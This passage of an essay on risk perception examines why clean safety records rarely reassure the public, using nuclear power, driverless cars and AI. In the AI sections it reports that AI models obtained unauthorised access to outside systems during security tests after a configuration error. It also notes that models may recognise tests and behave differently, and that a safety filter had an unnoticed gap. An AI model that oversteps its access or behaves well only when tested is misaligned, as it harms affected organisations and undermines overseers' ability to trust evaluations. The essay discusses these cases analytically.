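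Both explanations predict the opponents' responses, so those responses don't help decide between them. The supporters' responses are evidence against a bias towards bad news that affects everyone equally. The responses of people in the middle are evidence that some such bias exists, because these people had no strong opinion to confirm. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that the results mostly fitted prior attitudes, but that undecided people may still find negative information more informative than positive information.

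This combination is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reassure the public with a safety record. Supporters will accept the record, but they were not worried. Opponents will find reasons to doubt it. Undecided people are the most likely to change their minds, but a single accident may affect them more than the record does.

Cvetkovich and colleagues suggested that trust depends on whether people think the managers of a hazard share the values that matter in the situation, an idea known as the salient value similarity model. A low accident count won't change the mind of a resident who thinks that a plant's owners put output before safety. She may put it down to luck, or suspect that the owners have hidden accidents.

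The British respondents also considered labels on GM products, public consultation, making biotechnology companies liable for damage, and a test that could detect GM produce particularly important for keeping their trust in the regulation of GM crops. A label lets shoppers avoid GM food, a test lets someone else check for it, and liability makes the company pay for damage, but none of the four measures is an assurance that the food is safe. The citizens' board in Slovic's list worked similarly.

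### How news and conversation select for danger

People can only discount good news that reaches them. Kasperson and colleagues proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that information about a hazard passes through scientists, reporters, agencies, campaign groups and friends, among others. Each can strengthen or weaken the message by choosing what to repeat and how to describe it. The public's response may then lead to lost sales, stricter rules and suspicion of related technologies. The framework also allows for hazards that people hear too little about, so it does not imply that society always exaggerates. It is too general to predict whether a given piece of news will be strengthened or weakened, and researchers have had to test its parts separately.

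Part of the explanation is the choice of news. In *News, Politics, and Negativity*, Soroka and McAdams (2015) suspected that bad news dominates partly because audiences respond to it more. Each of their 63 participants sat alone in a quiet room and watched seven real stories from Canadian television news while sensors recorded their heart rate and fingertip sweat. The first was always a dull story about a film festival. The other six came in random order from a set of eight, which ranged from one about a boy who had survived leukaemia to one about a baby whose mother had assaulted her.

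In an experiment by Soroka and McAdams, negative stories produced stronger and longer reactions than positive ones. They argue that journalists will therefore tend to choose negative stories, because journalists are human too and want people's attention. The experiment supports their claim about audiences, but they measured arousal and attention, not what people believed afterwards or what editors chose to run.

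Conversation is the other main route, and it can grow quickly. Jagiello and Hills (2018) note in *Bad News Has Wings* that after doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States, Twitter posts mentioning the disease rose from 100 a minute to 6,000, and soon included false claims that it spreads through air, water and food. To see how such messages change, Jagiello and Hills ran a controlled version of the children's game of telephone with 154 people in 14 chains.

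Seven chains passed on information about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, which the participants dreaded less. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message, wrote a new one, and so on down the chain. Jagiello and Hills counted the positive and negative statements in every message and calculated the negative share:

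negative share = negative statements ÷ (negative statements + positive statements)

The first readers started from articles with a negative share of 50%. Across all messages, the share averaged 74% for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives. It was higher from the fifth person onwards than among the first four. When the topics were analysed separately, the rise along the chain was statistically significant only for nuclear energy.

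In Jagiello and Hills's data, people passed on more bad news than good about both subjects, and more so about nuclear energy. Jagiello and Hills also conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics, but the difference was not significant in their own test.

The messages also made the topics seem more dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the danger of their topic about 13 points higher after taking part than before, with no difference between the two topics. People who received more negative messages increased their ratings more and wrote more negative messages. People who already knew more about the subject changed their ratings less.

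The chains split into two branches at the sixth person, to test whether the original facts could undo the drift. In one branch, the sixth person read the previous message and all four original articles, while in the other they read only the message. Those who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch, and added many more new statements. But their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than those of the first readers, and not significantly less negative than those in the branch without the articles.

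The first and sixth people in the informed branch had read the same articles, so something else must have caused the difference between their messages. Jagiello and Hills think the earlier message probably led readers to pick out the negative facts and pass over the positive ones. This suggests that a correct account has less effect when it follows a frightening one than when it comes first. However, with only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the articles.

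The articles were balanced in number, but the bad news was more serious. Much of the good news about nuclear energy concerned jobs, taxes and electricity sales, while the bad news included Chernobyl, Fukushima and cancer in children. Someone who could pass on only three facts might sensibly choose the ones about cancer. None of the nuclear articles gave the number of accidents per year of reactor operation. The experiment shows that balanced information becomes unbalanced as people pass it on, but it did not test a safety record.

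### Which experts seem credible

The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that people filter information through the groups they belong to as well as through their individual opinions. His theory, cultural cognition, holds that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. He sorts people on two scales adapted from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. One runs from favouring social hierarchy to favouring equality, and the other from putting the individual first to putting the community first. People who favour equality and community tend to see nuclear power as dangerous, while those who favour hierarchy and individual freedom tend to think it safe.

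In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed about 1,500 Americans the photograph and impressive credentials of an invented scientist. They also gave each person an extract from his supposed book, about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns, which concluded either that the risk was high or that it was low. Participants were much more likely to consider him a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when he reached the conclusion common in their own group, although his credentials were the same in both versions.

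These results imply that people judge a distinguished scientist partly by what the scientist endorses, so a company may not overcome distrust by recruiting one to endorse its record. Kahan thinks judging experts this way can make sense for an individual. One person's view of nuclear waste has no effect on how the government stores it, but that person can lose the respect of friends and colleagues by holding a view they reject. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have disagreed about whether governments should treat fears of this kind as errors.

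In Jagiello and Hills's chains, people who knew more were harder to frighten. Kahan's theory predicts that knowledge can instead deepen disagreement between groups. In 2012, Kahan and colleagues reported that Americans with more scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were more divided over climate change, because they were better at defending their group's view. Both findings can be true, since knowledge may protect people from the latest alarming message while also helping them hold on to opinions they already have.

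Recent American attitudes to AI look like an example of group influence. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while the figure for all Americans stayed at about 46%. Axios (2026) reported a similar change in the reputation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Republicans scored it 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

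Both parties had the same AI systems and incidents to consider, so a change in the safety record can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, which probably matters more. The Rutgers researchers didn't recruit a random sample or test Kahan's theory, and the mix of people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans may have changed. The parties hardly differed on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour of strict rules.

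### How far people trust AI companies

The companies that make AI are less popular than AI itself. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans had a favourable view of AI in early October and 45% an unfavourable one, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Yet most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests, according to Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026). Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the big AI firms. Tobacco and gambling companies are still far more unpopular there, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

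The most detailed figures come from a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, commissioned by Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes Claude. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. State and local government scored 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its industry, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust.

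Other polls asked different questions and found somewhat more trust, though still only among a minority. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives connected with AI. Sixty-nine per cent did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

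Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust of AI almost entirely in the rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, the share of people who trusted AI was on average about 50 percentage points larger than the share who distrusted it. Since people in all these places use many of the same products, the difference probably has more to do with their institutions, news and expectations than with how often the products cause harm.

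These polls are only indirect evidence about whether people would believe a published safety record. Anthropic's respondents were thinking about who should make decisions, and someone can oppose letting a company set the rules and still believe its count of incidents. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey by the polling firm Verasight, is more direct evidence. It found that 89% of adults want the law to make AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share want independent reviewers to examine those systems before release, and 80% want the federal government to be able to block a risky one. 43% think rules the industry drafts for itself mainly benefit the companies, and 9% think they mainly protect the public.

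People who want both the results and an outside review seem to find the results useful but not to think a company's word for them is enough. An AI company that publishes its own clean record faces several of the obstacles that the risk researchers found. Few people trust the source, findings of safety are harder to believe than findings of danger, and reporters have little to write about when nothing has gone wrong.

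Independent experts would start from a better position, since nearly three times as many people trust them. Even so, Siegrist and Cvetkovich's first study implies that people would doubt the experts' good news more than their bad news. Slovic's students, the British respondents and Verasight's respondents all gave weight to arrangements that let outsiders check or stop a company. Such arrangements might increase trust more than a better spokesman would.

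A company's report of its own failures should be easier to believe than its report of a year without any, because it has no obvious motive to invent failures. A record that includes some incidents might therefore be more credible than one with none. But each incident is bad news, and Slovic found that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. Whether publishing helps the company may depend on whether people would have found out anyway, since a cover-up damaged trust more than almost anything else on Slovic's list of events.

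## The view that a clean record is weak evidence against disaster

If a disaster is rare enough, ten years without one are almost as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, so even an honest and complete safety record should change few minds. On this view, people who believe a technology's spotless record and still fear it may be reading the evidence correctly.

### How much a run of zeros can prove

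A clean record does rule out high accident rates. Suppose each use of a technology has the same small chance *p* of ending in an accident, and that one use does not affect another. The chance of getting through one use safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

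(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

That is an upper bound, not a best guess. Someone who hears of 1,000 clean uses and expects 3 accidents in the next 1,000 is too pessimistic, because lower rates fit the record better. By the same rule, a clean record shows that a technology is no worse than its benchmark once the benchmark would have produced three accidents over the same amount of use. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two, so its record there falls a little short of that threshold. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of the same result.

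In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do that. Google, whose project later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one, which the same hundred cars could drive in two months.

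The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If there are deaths, the required mileage rises steeply.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
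| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. For a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers, the mileage needed to detect the difference in deaths rises to 215 billion. Human driving has also become safer. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the old rate would now be more dangerous than the average human driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the roads, which means the public may have to take the risk before anyone can measure it.

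The software engineer Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called one of the resulting estimates, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, "just silly", because the fleet need not be limited to a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right about cars, and Waymo's had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz. But analysts cited there note that catastrophic crashes are so rare that the counts behind Waymo's figures remain small.

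A larger fleet helps much less when the event is far rarer than a road death. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, defended Kalra and Paddock in the exchange that Jones quotes. He and Bev Littlewood had studied commercial aviation in 1993, where the target is about one accident in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this from flight experience alone would take 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that test flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence that engineers already had. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of the worst credible accident at about 1 in 2 million a year, and confirming that from a clean record would take 6 million years with a hundred reactors running.

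### Common harms and rare ones

The rule of three ignores whatever people knew before the record began. Bayes' theorem takes it into account. A person starts with odds that a technology is dangerous and multiplies them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if the technology is dangerous ÷ chance of the record if it is safe)

Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to have a 1% chance of catastrophe each year or no chance at all. Ten years without a catastrophe would be certain if the technology were safe, and would have a probability of 0.99^10, or about 0.904, if it were dangerous. Her odds that it is dangerous would therefore fall from 1 to 1 to about 0.904 to 1, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 47.5%. After a hundred clean years it would still be about 27%, and getting it down to 5% would take almost three centuries. A single catastrophe,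 however, would make her certain that the technology is dangerous, because a safe one could not have caused it.

Now suppose that the harm is an injury, and that she is unsure whether it happens 12 times a year on average or 1.2 times. If injuries occur independently, the chance of a year without any is about 6 in a million at the higher rate and about 30% at the lower one. One clean year therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.00002. A year with a single injury would multiply them by about 0.0002 and leave her almost as sure, so the record of a common harm can be strong evidence even if it isn't clean.

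A technology can cause both routine deaths and rare disasters. If one kills 10 people in an ordinary year and also has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000, it kills an average of 110 people a year over the long run. In most decades, though, only the routine deaths would occur. An operator could report those deaths honestly and still leave out ten-elevenths of the danger.

Since a clean record barely changes beliefs about rare disasters, people who disagreed at the start will still disagree later. An engineer who initially saw a 1% chance that the technology is dangerous would put it at 0.9% after the ten clean years, while her neighbour would put it at 47.5%, and both would have updated correctly. Strigini similarly argues that people's confidence in driverless cars after a period of safe operation depends heavily on their confidence beforehand.

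The engineer's 1% has to come from other evidence, such as the design, tests of components, or counts of smaller failures. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, engineers can count how often each one fails alone and multiply the rates. This works only if the safeguards fail independently, and a flood or a badly trained crew could easily make them fail together. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, accelerated testing and pilot schemes for driverless cars, but expect some uncertainty to remain. Lay people's estimates of rare disasters therefore depend much more on trust in the people doing this work than their estimates of common injuries do.

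### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the technology and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini accepts that this is normally false but still finds the calculations useful, because a safety claim that fails under the most favourable assumptions will also fail under realistic ones.

Software updates make the problem severe. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 20 million miles between major updates. If each update could change how the car drives, the record for the current version never exceeds 20 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Most of the software carries over from one version to the next, so hardly anyone would discard all the earlier miles, but how many of them to count is a judgment that can't be made from mileage alone.

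New surroundings raise the same difficulty. A fleet that learned to drive on mapped city streets in dry weather has little record on icy country roads, however many miles it has driven. A high accident rate on the new roads would also barely change the fleet's average at first, because those miles are a small share of the total.

A record can look clean because nobody noticed the incidents. If only a fraction *d* of incidents ever comes to light, zero known incidents in *n* uses gives an upper bound of 3/(*d* × *n*) on the incident rate, so a company that detects half of its incidents needs twice as many uses to establish the same bound. Nobody can read *d* from the record itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had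 been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three such incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious, which is good evidence that few others exist. But until August, the count for January would have been zero, and readers could not have known it was wrong.

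Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. The lack of known misuse during those months is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed at the time.

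### Safe because the models were limited

Companies that develop AI face these problems at the same time, because they replace their models every few months and mainly fear events that have never happened. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to mid-July, Anthropic relied partly on experience with earlier models to argue that its current ones were unlikely to be severely misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It acknowledged that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, in which case their good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

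METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

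Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the chance of a clean year is close to 100% whether or not the model is misaligned. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is then about 1, so the clean year is almost no evidence about the model's aims. Like a small child's record of never having crashed a car, the clean record is genuine, but the reason for it will disappear as models become more capable.

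METR's other work suggests that the reason may already be weakening. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

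A clean period can still be some evidence of safety. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted weeks of public use without a major incident as part of the evidence that the risk was low. A popular model performs so many tasks in a few weeks that a fault occurring once in a million tasks would have appeared many times. But those weeks would not have exposed a model that misbehaved only in a situation that had not yet arisen.

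Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he was still very worried about later ones. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead. Engineers in the 1970s could at least use fault trees to estimate risk. A member of the public who knows that the latest models have caused no catastrophe but still worries about the next ones agrees with several of the people who study them.

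### Accidents that kill no one

Even a harmless accident can be strong evidence of danger if clean years are weak evidence of safety. Slovic's *Perception of risk* develops this idea by treating accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people already understand how trains crash. A small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a reactor or a genetics laboratory, can have enormous consequences if people see it as a sign of worse to come.

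Slovic's main example is the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. A relief valve in one reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Believing the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Nobody died, and experts expected few if any later cancers. Yet the accident led to huge costs for the owner, stricter regulation, and greater opposition to nuclear power. Slovic thought no other accident in American history had cost society as much.

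Three Mile Island counts as zero in a table of deaths, the same as a year in which nothing happened, but it revealed failures by the people running reactors. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at a plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake but recovered in time, and the engineers who saw the danger failed to get a warning to other plants. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the accident, American power reactors had operated for only a few hundred years in total, so if that figure was right, a core melt so early was very unlikely.

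Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that engineers understand reactors poorly. She thinks a surprising accident has a 20% chance of happening in a given period if they do, and a 1% chance if they don't. After one such accident, she should think there is about a 69% chance that they understand reactors poorly. If she also thinks the yearly chance of a disastrous release is 1 in 1,000 at badly understood plants and 1 in a million at well-understood ones, her estimate of that chance rises about sevenfold, even though the accident hurt nobody. A train crash of a familiar kind would barely change her estimates, because it is about equally likely whether engineers understand reactors well or poorly.

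The nuclear industry could fairly reply that the containment building at Three Mile Island kept in almost all of the radioactive material, so the accident was also evidence that a core can melt without contaminating the surrounding region. A careful observer would have raised her estimate of how often cores melt and lowered her estimate of how often a melted core leads to disaster. Whether the two changes cancelled out depended on how much she had trusted the containment beforehand. People who concluded only that reactors fail, or only that the containment worked, overlooked part of the evidence.

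### Whether people reason this way

People can reach the conclusion Bayes' theorem supports without knowing the theorem, but their fears often don't track the evidence on rare disasters consistently across hazards. Few people who live below a large dam seem to think about it much, though a collapse could kill thousands in a night. Fear can also rise when people learn nothing about the chance of an accident, as it did in Jagiello and Hills's chains.

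The view explains fear of flying less well. Suppose airlines had 30 fatal accidents in 200 million flights. One more would raise the estimated rate by about 3%, and a traveller who cancels a holiday because of that accident is not responding to the change in the rate. Flying has one of the most informative safety records of any technology, yet the 2013 raters dreaded it more than driving, which they scored as riskier. Dread of vaccines had also risen, despite their even longer history of use.

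Defenders of the view can reply that an inconsistency between people's fears of dams and reactors does not show which fear is mistaken. People may worry too little about dams and the right amount about reactors. A belief can also be correct whatever caused it, so even if the fear of reactors comes from dread, a clean record may still give people no good reason to stop fearing them.

The argument that a clean record is weak evidence against disaster justifies fear only when there is already a reason to think a disaster could happen. Otherwise the same reasoning would justify fearing bicycles and toasters, since a clean record does not rule out an undiscovered catastrophe from those either. A reactor is different because there is a known way it could cause a disaster, by releasing its radioactive core, and real doubt about how likely that is. Even then, someone who starts with an exaggerated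 estimate of the risk will keep most of the exaggeration, because a clean record lowers unreasonable estimates slowly too.

*Rating the Risks* provides the best sign that people sometimes do reason this way. The League members and students expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an average year than any of the other twenty-nine hazards, yet they ranked it the riskiest of all. They believed the industry's good record but feared an unusually bad year. They would have learned almost nothing new from another clean year, which makes the failure of the industry's reassurance in the 1970s much less puzzling than it seemed to the engineers.

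This view explains much of the fear of nuclear power and of catastrophe from AI, where the harm people have in mind is rare or has never occurred. It explains little of the fear of flying or of vaccines. Driverless cars fall in between. Their mileage is now large enough to show whether they injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it is only beginning to show whether they kill fewer. Their record also cannot rule out a software fault that makes thousands of cars fail on the same day. But passengers can be nervous in a driverless taxi without fearing such a fault, and the record is strong evidence about the risk of an ordinary crash. Passengers who remain frightened of one either have not heard that evidence, do not believe it, or do not think it addresses their fear.

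## Where fear has fallen and where it has not

Driverless taxis have carried passengers in several American cities for years, so if fear fades as people live with a technology, fear of these cars should have fallen by now. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, expects it to fade. In a *San Francisco Chronicle* article that Mass Transit republished, he compared the cars to lifts, which also once had drivers and frightened people. Polls in San Francisco support his view, but national polls mostly do not.

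### Opinion across the United States

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over that distance, while Waymo had about 3. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes of any severity per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, and 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The benchmark may be too high, but it would have to be far too high to account for a gap that wide. A comparison that the company's researchers published in 2024 covered only 7.1 million miles.

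Public opinion of driverless cars did not improve as their safety record grew. In the Gallup polls that James compares, the share of Americans who thought the roads would be safest with only human drivers rose from 29% in 2018 to 36% in October 2025, while the share who thought all-driverless roads would be safest fell from 18% to 13%. Over the same period, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

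For a time, Americans seemed to be warming to driverless cars. In late 2024, YouGov found that 35% were enthusiastic about them and 32% favoured driverless taxis where they lived, both higher than in 2023. By September 2025, the figures had fallen to 25% and 24%, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars*. Each survey had a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain both drops.

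In the September survey, 70% thought riding in a car driven by an average person was safer than riding in a driverless car, and 7% thought the reverse. If driverless cars became widespread, 42% expected more deaths and injuries on the roads and 16% expected fewer. These beliefs about how often harm happens conflict with Waymo's figures, though the questions covered every company's cars. Some respondents saw progress, with 35% thinking driverless cars were safer than five years earlier and 22% thinking they were less safe.

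AAA has the longest series of surveys on fear of self-driving cars, and its results have risen and fallen too sharply to reflect a steadily growing safety record. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Finds Americans Afraid of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) reported that three in four drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and Fortune (2017) put the figure at 78% a year later. It fell to 63% in late 2017 and rose to 73% by the following spring, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Between those two surveys, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A year after the crash, more than 70% of drivers were still afraid, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which AAA blamed on well-publicised accidents.

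Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* puts fear of self-driving vehicles at 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) puts it at 61% in 2025. The samples were about a thousand people, so the fall from 66% to 61% could be noise. Fear was lower in 2025 than in 2017, which supports the view that it wears off, but higher than in 2022, when Waymo had hardly begun to build its safety record. Trust was also lower in 2025 than in 2022. Kelley Blue Book reported 15% for 2022, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* gives 9% for 2024 and 13% for 2025.

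All these polls question different people each time, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked the same 316 drivers in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. It asked how much automation they would be most comfortable with in their own car if cost were no barrier. Of those who first chose a car that drives itself entirely, either everywhere or only in some conditions, more than half later chose less automation. Some drivers moved toward more automation, but the Foundation's figures imply that the share choosing a self-driving car fell from about 34% to about 25%. The group does not represent all American drivers, and most of its members had probably never ridden in a robotaxi.

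In the Foundation's larger samples, drivers came to trust systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and they worried less about them. Familiarity is a natural explanation, since many newer cars have such systems, but the finding also fits the view that people fear losing control, since the driver stays in charge. Comfort with fully automated trains also rose between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with robotaxis fell. Control cannot explain this difference, because a train passenger has no more control than a taxi passenger. It may matter that trains run on tracks and that driverless trains are rarely in the news. The Foundation suspects that coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and into police scenes has shaped opinion of them.

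Vehicle owners have learned more about self-driving technology without becoming much more confident in it. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in April 2026. The company's confidence index, which combines comfort and willingness to buy, was 39 out of 100 in both years.

### San Francisco and Los Angeles

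Support for driverless cars has grown in San Francisco, where people have had more exposure to them than almost anywhere else. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, asked voters whether they supported letting driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35% to 16% (GrowSF, *Autonomous Vehicle Support*, 2025).

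When the pollsters asked the 539 supporters to give their reasons in their own words, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, the most common reason. Another 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing services with a driver. The first group makes up about a fifth of all the voters polled, and they volunteered this belief. Two months later, only 7% of Americans chose it when YouGov offered it as an answer. The two polls asked different questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

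GrowSF, which welcomes the change, credits it to familiarity, reliability and the safety record. Its poll cannot show how much each contributed, because the pollsters did not ask people who had changed their minds why they had done so. A person who likes the cars for their convenience may also judge them safe, as the affect heuristic predicts. The *Chronicle*, which has no such stake, also found more support than opposition when it polled 1,077 registered voters in 2026. Of these, 42% thought self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Self-described progressives opposed the cars by 30% to 25%, while moderates favoured them by 54% to 10%.

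The trend looks more favorable because polling began during a bad period for driverless cars. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. Within days, stalled Cruise cars had blocked a street and one had collided with a fire engine. GrowSF ran its first poll a few weeks later. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding information about the crash, and Cruise never resumed driverless service in the city.

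By July 2025, San Franciscans answering a question about driverless taxis were in practice judging Waymo, so some of the rise may reflect the departure of the worse operator. That is as consistent with concern about safety as with familiarity, since people seem to have blamed the crash on the company responsible rather than on all driverless cars. National opinion hardly changed after the crash. AAA's figure had jumped by thirteen points before it and was two points lower in the first survey afterwards.

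Later failures did not undo the change in San Francisco. The *Chronicle* poll came after a power cut in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymo cars stuck at junctions, and after Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded lane in San Antonio and been swept away by a creek. If bad events outweigh good ones, as Slovic claims, these should have done more damage. But nobody died in either incident, and most San Franciscans had years of uneventful encounters with the cars to weigh against them.

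Los Angeles is a harder case for the familiarity view. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 67 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, while its benchmark implies about ten. Yet in a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, only 9% rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents or injuries. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports that this was the lowest score for any form of transport. However, residents also gave low ratings to buses (19%) and private cars (27%), and the difference between driverless taxis and Uber or Lyft (12%) was not statistically significant.

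Only 5% of Los Angeles residents had taken a driverless taxi in the previous year, but more residents thought autonomous vehicles were safe from harassment or crime (23%) than thought the same of Uber and Lyft (17%). Women accounted for almost all of the difference.

### People who have ridden in one

Surveys that separate riders from non-riders find very large differences. The table also includes the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's survey, which compared more than 3,000 consumers by where they live (Kothari, *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*). The Pew Research Center's figures come from Bishop (2026), *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*.

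| Source | What people said | Have ridden, or live where Waymo operates | Others |
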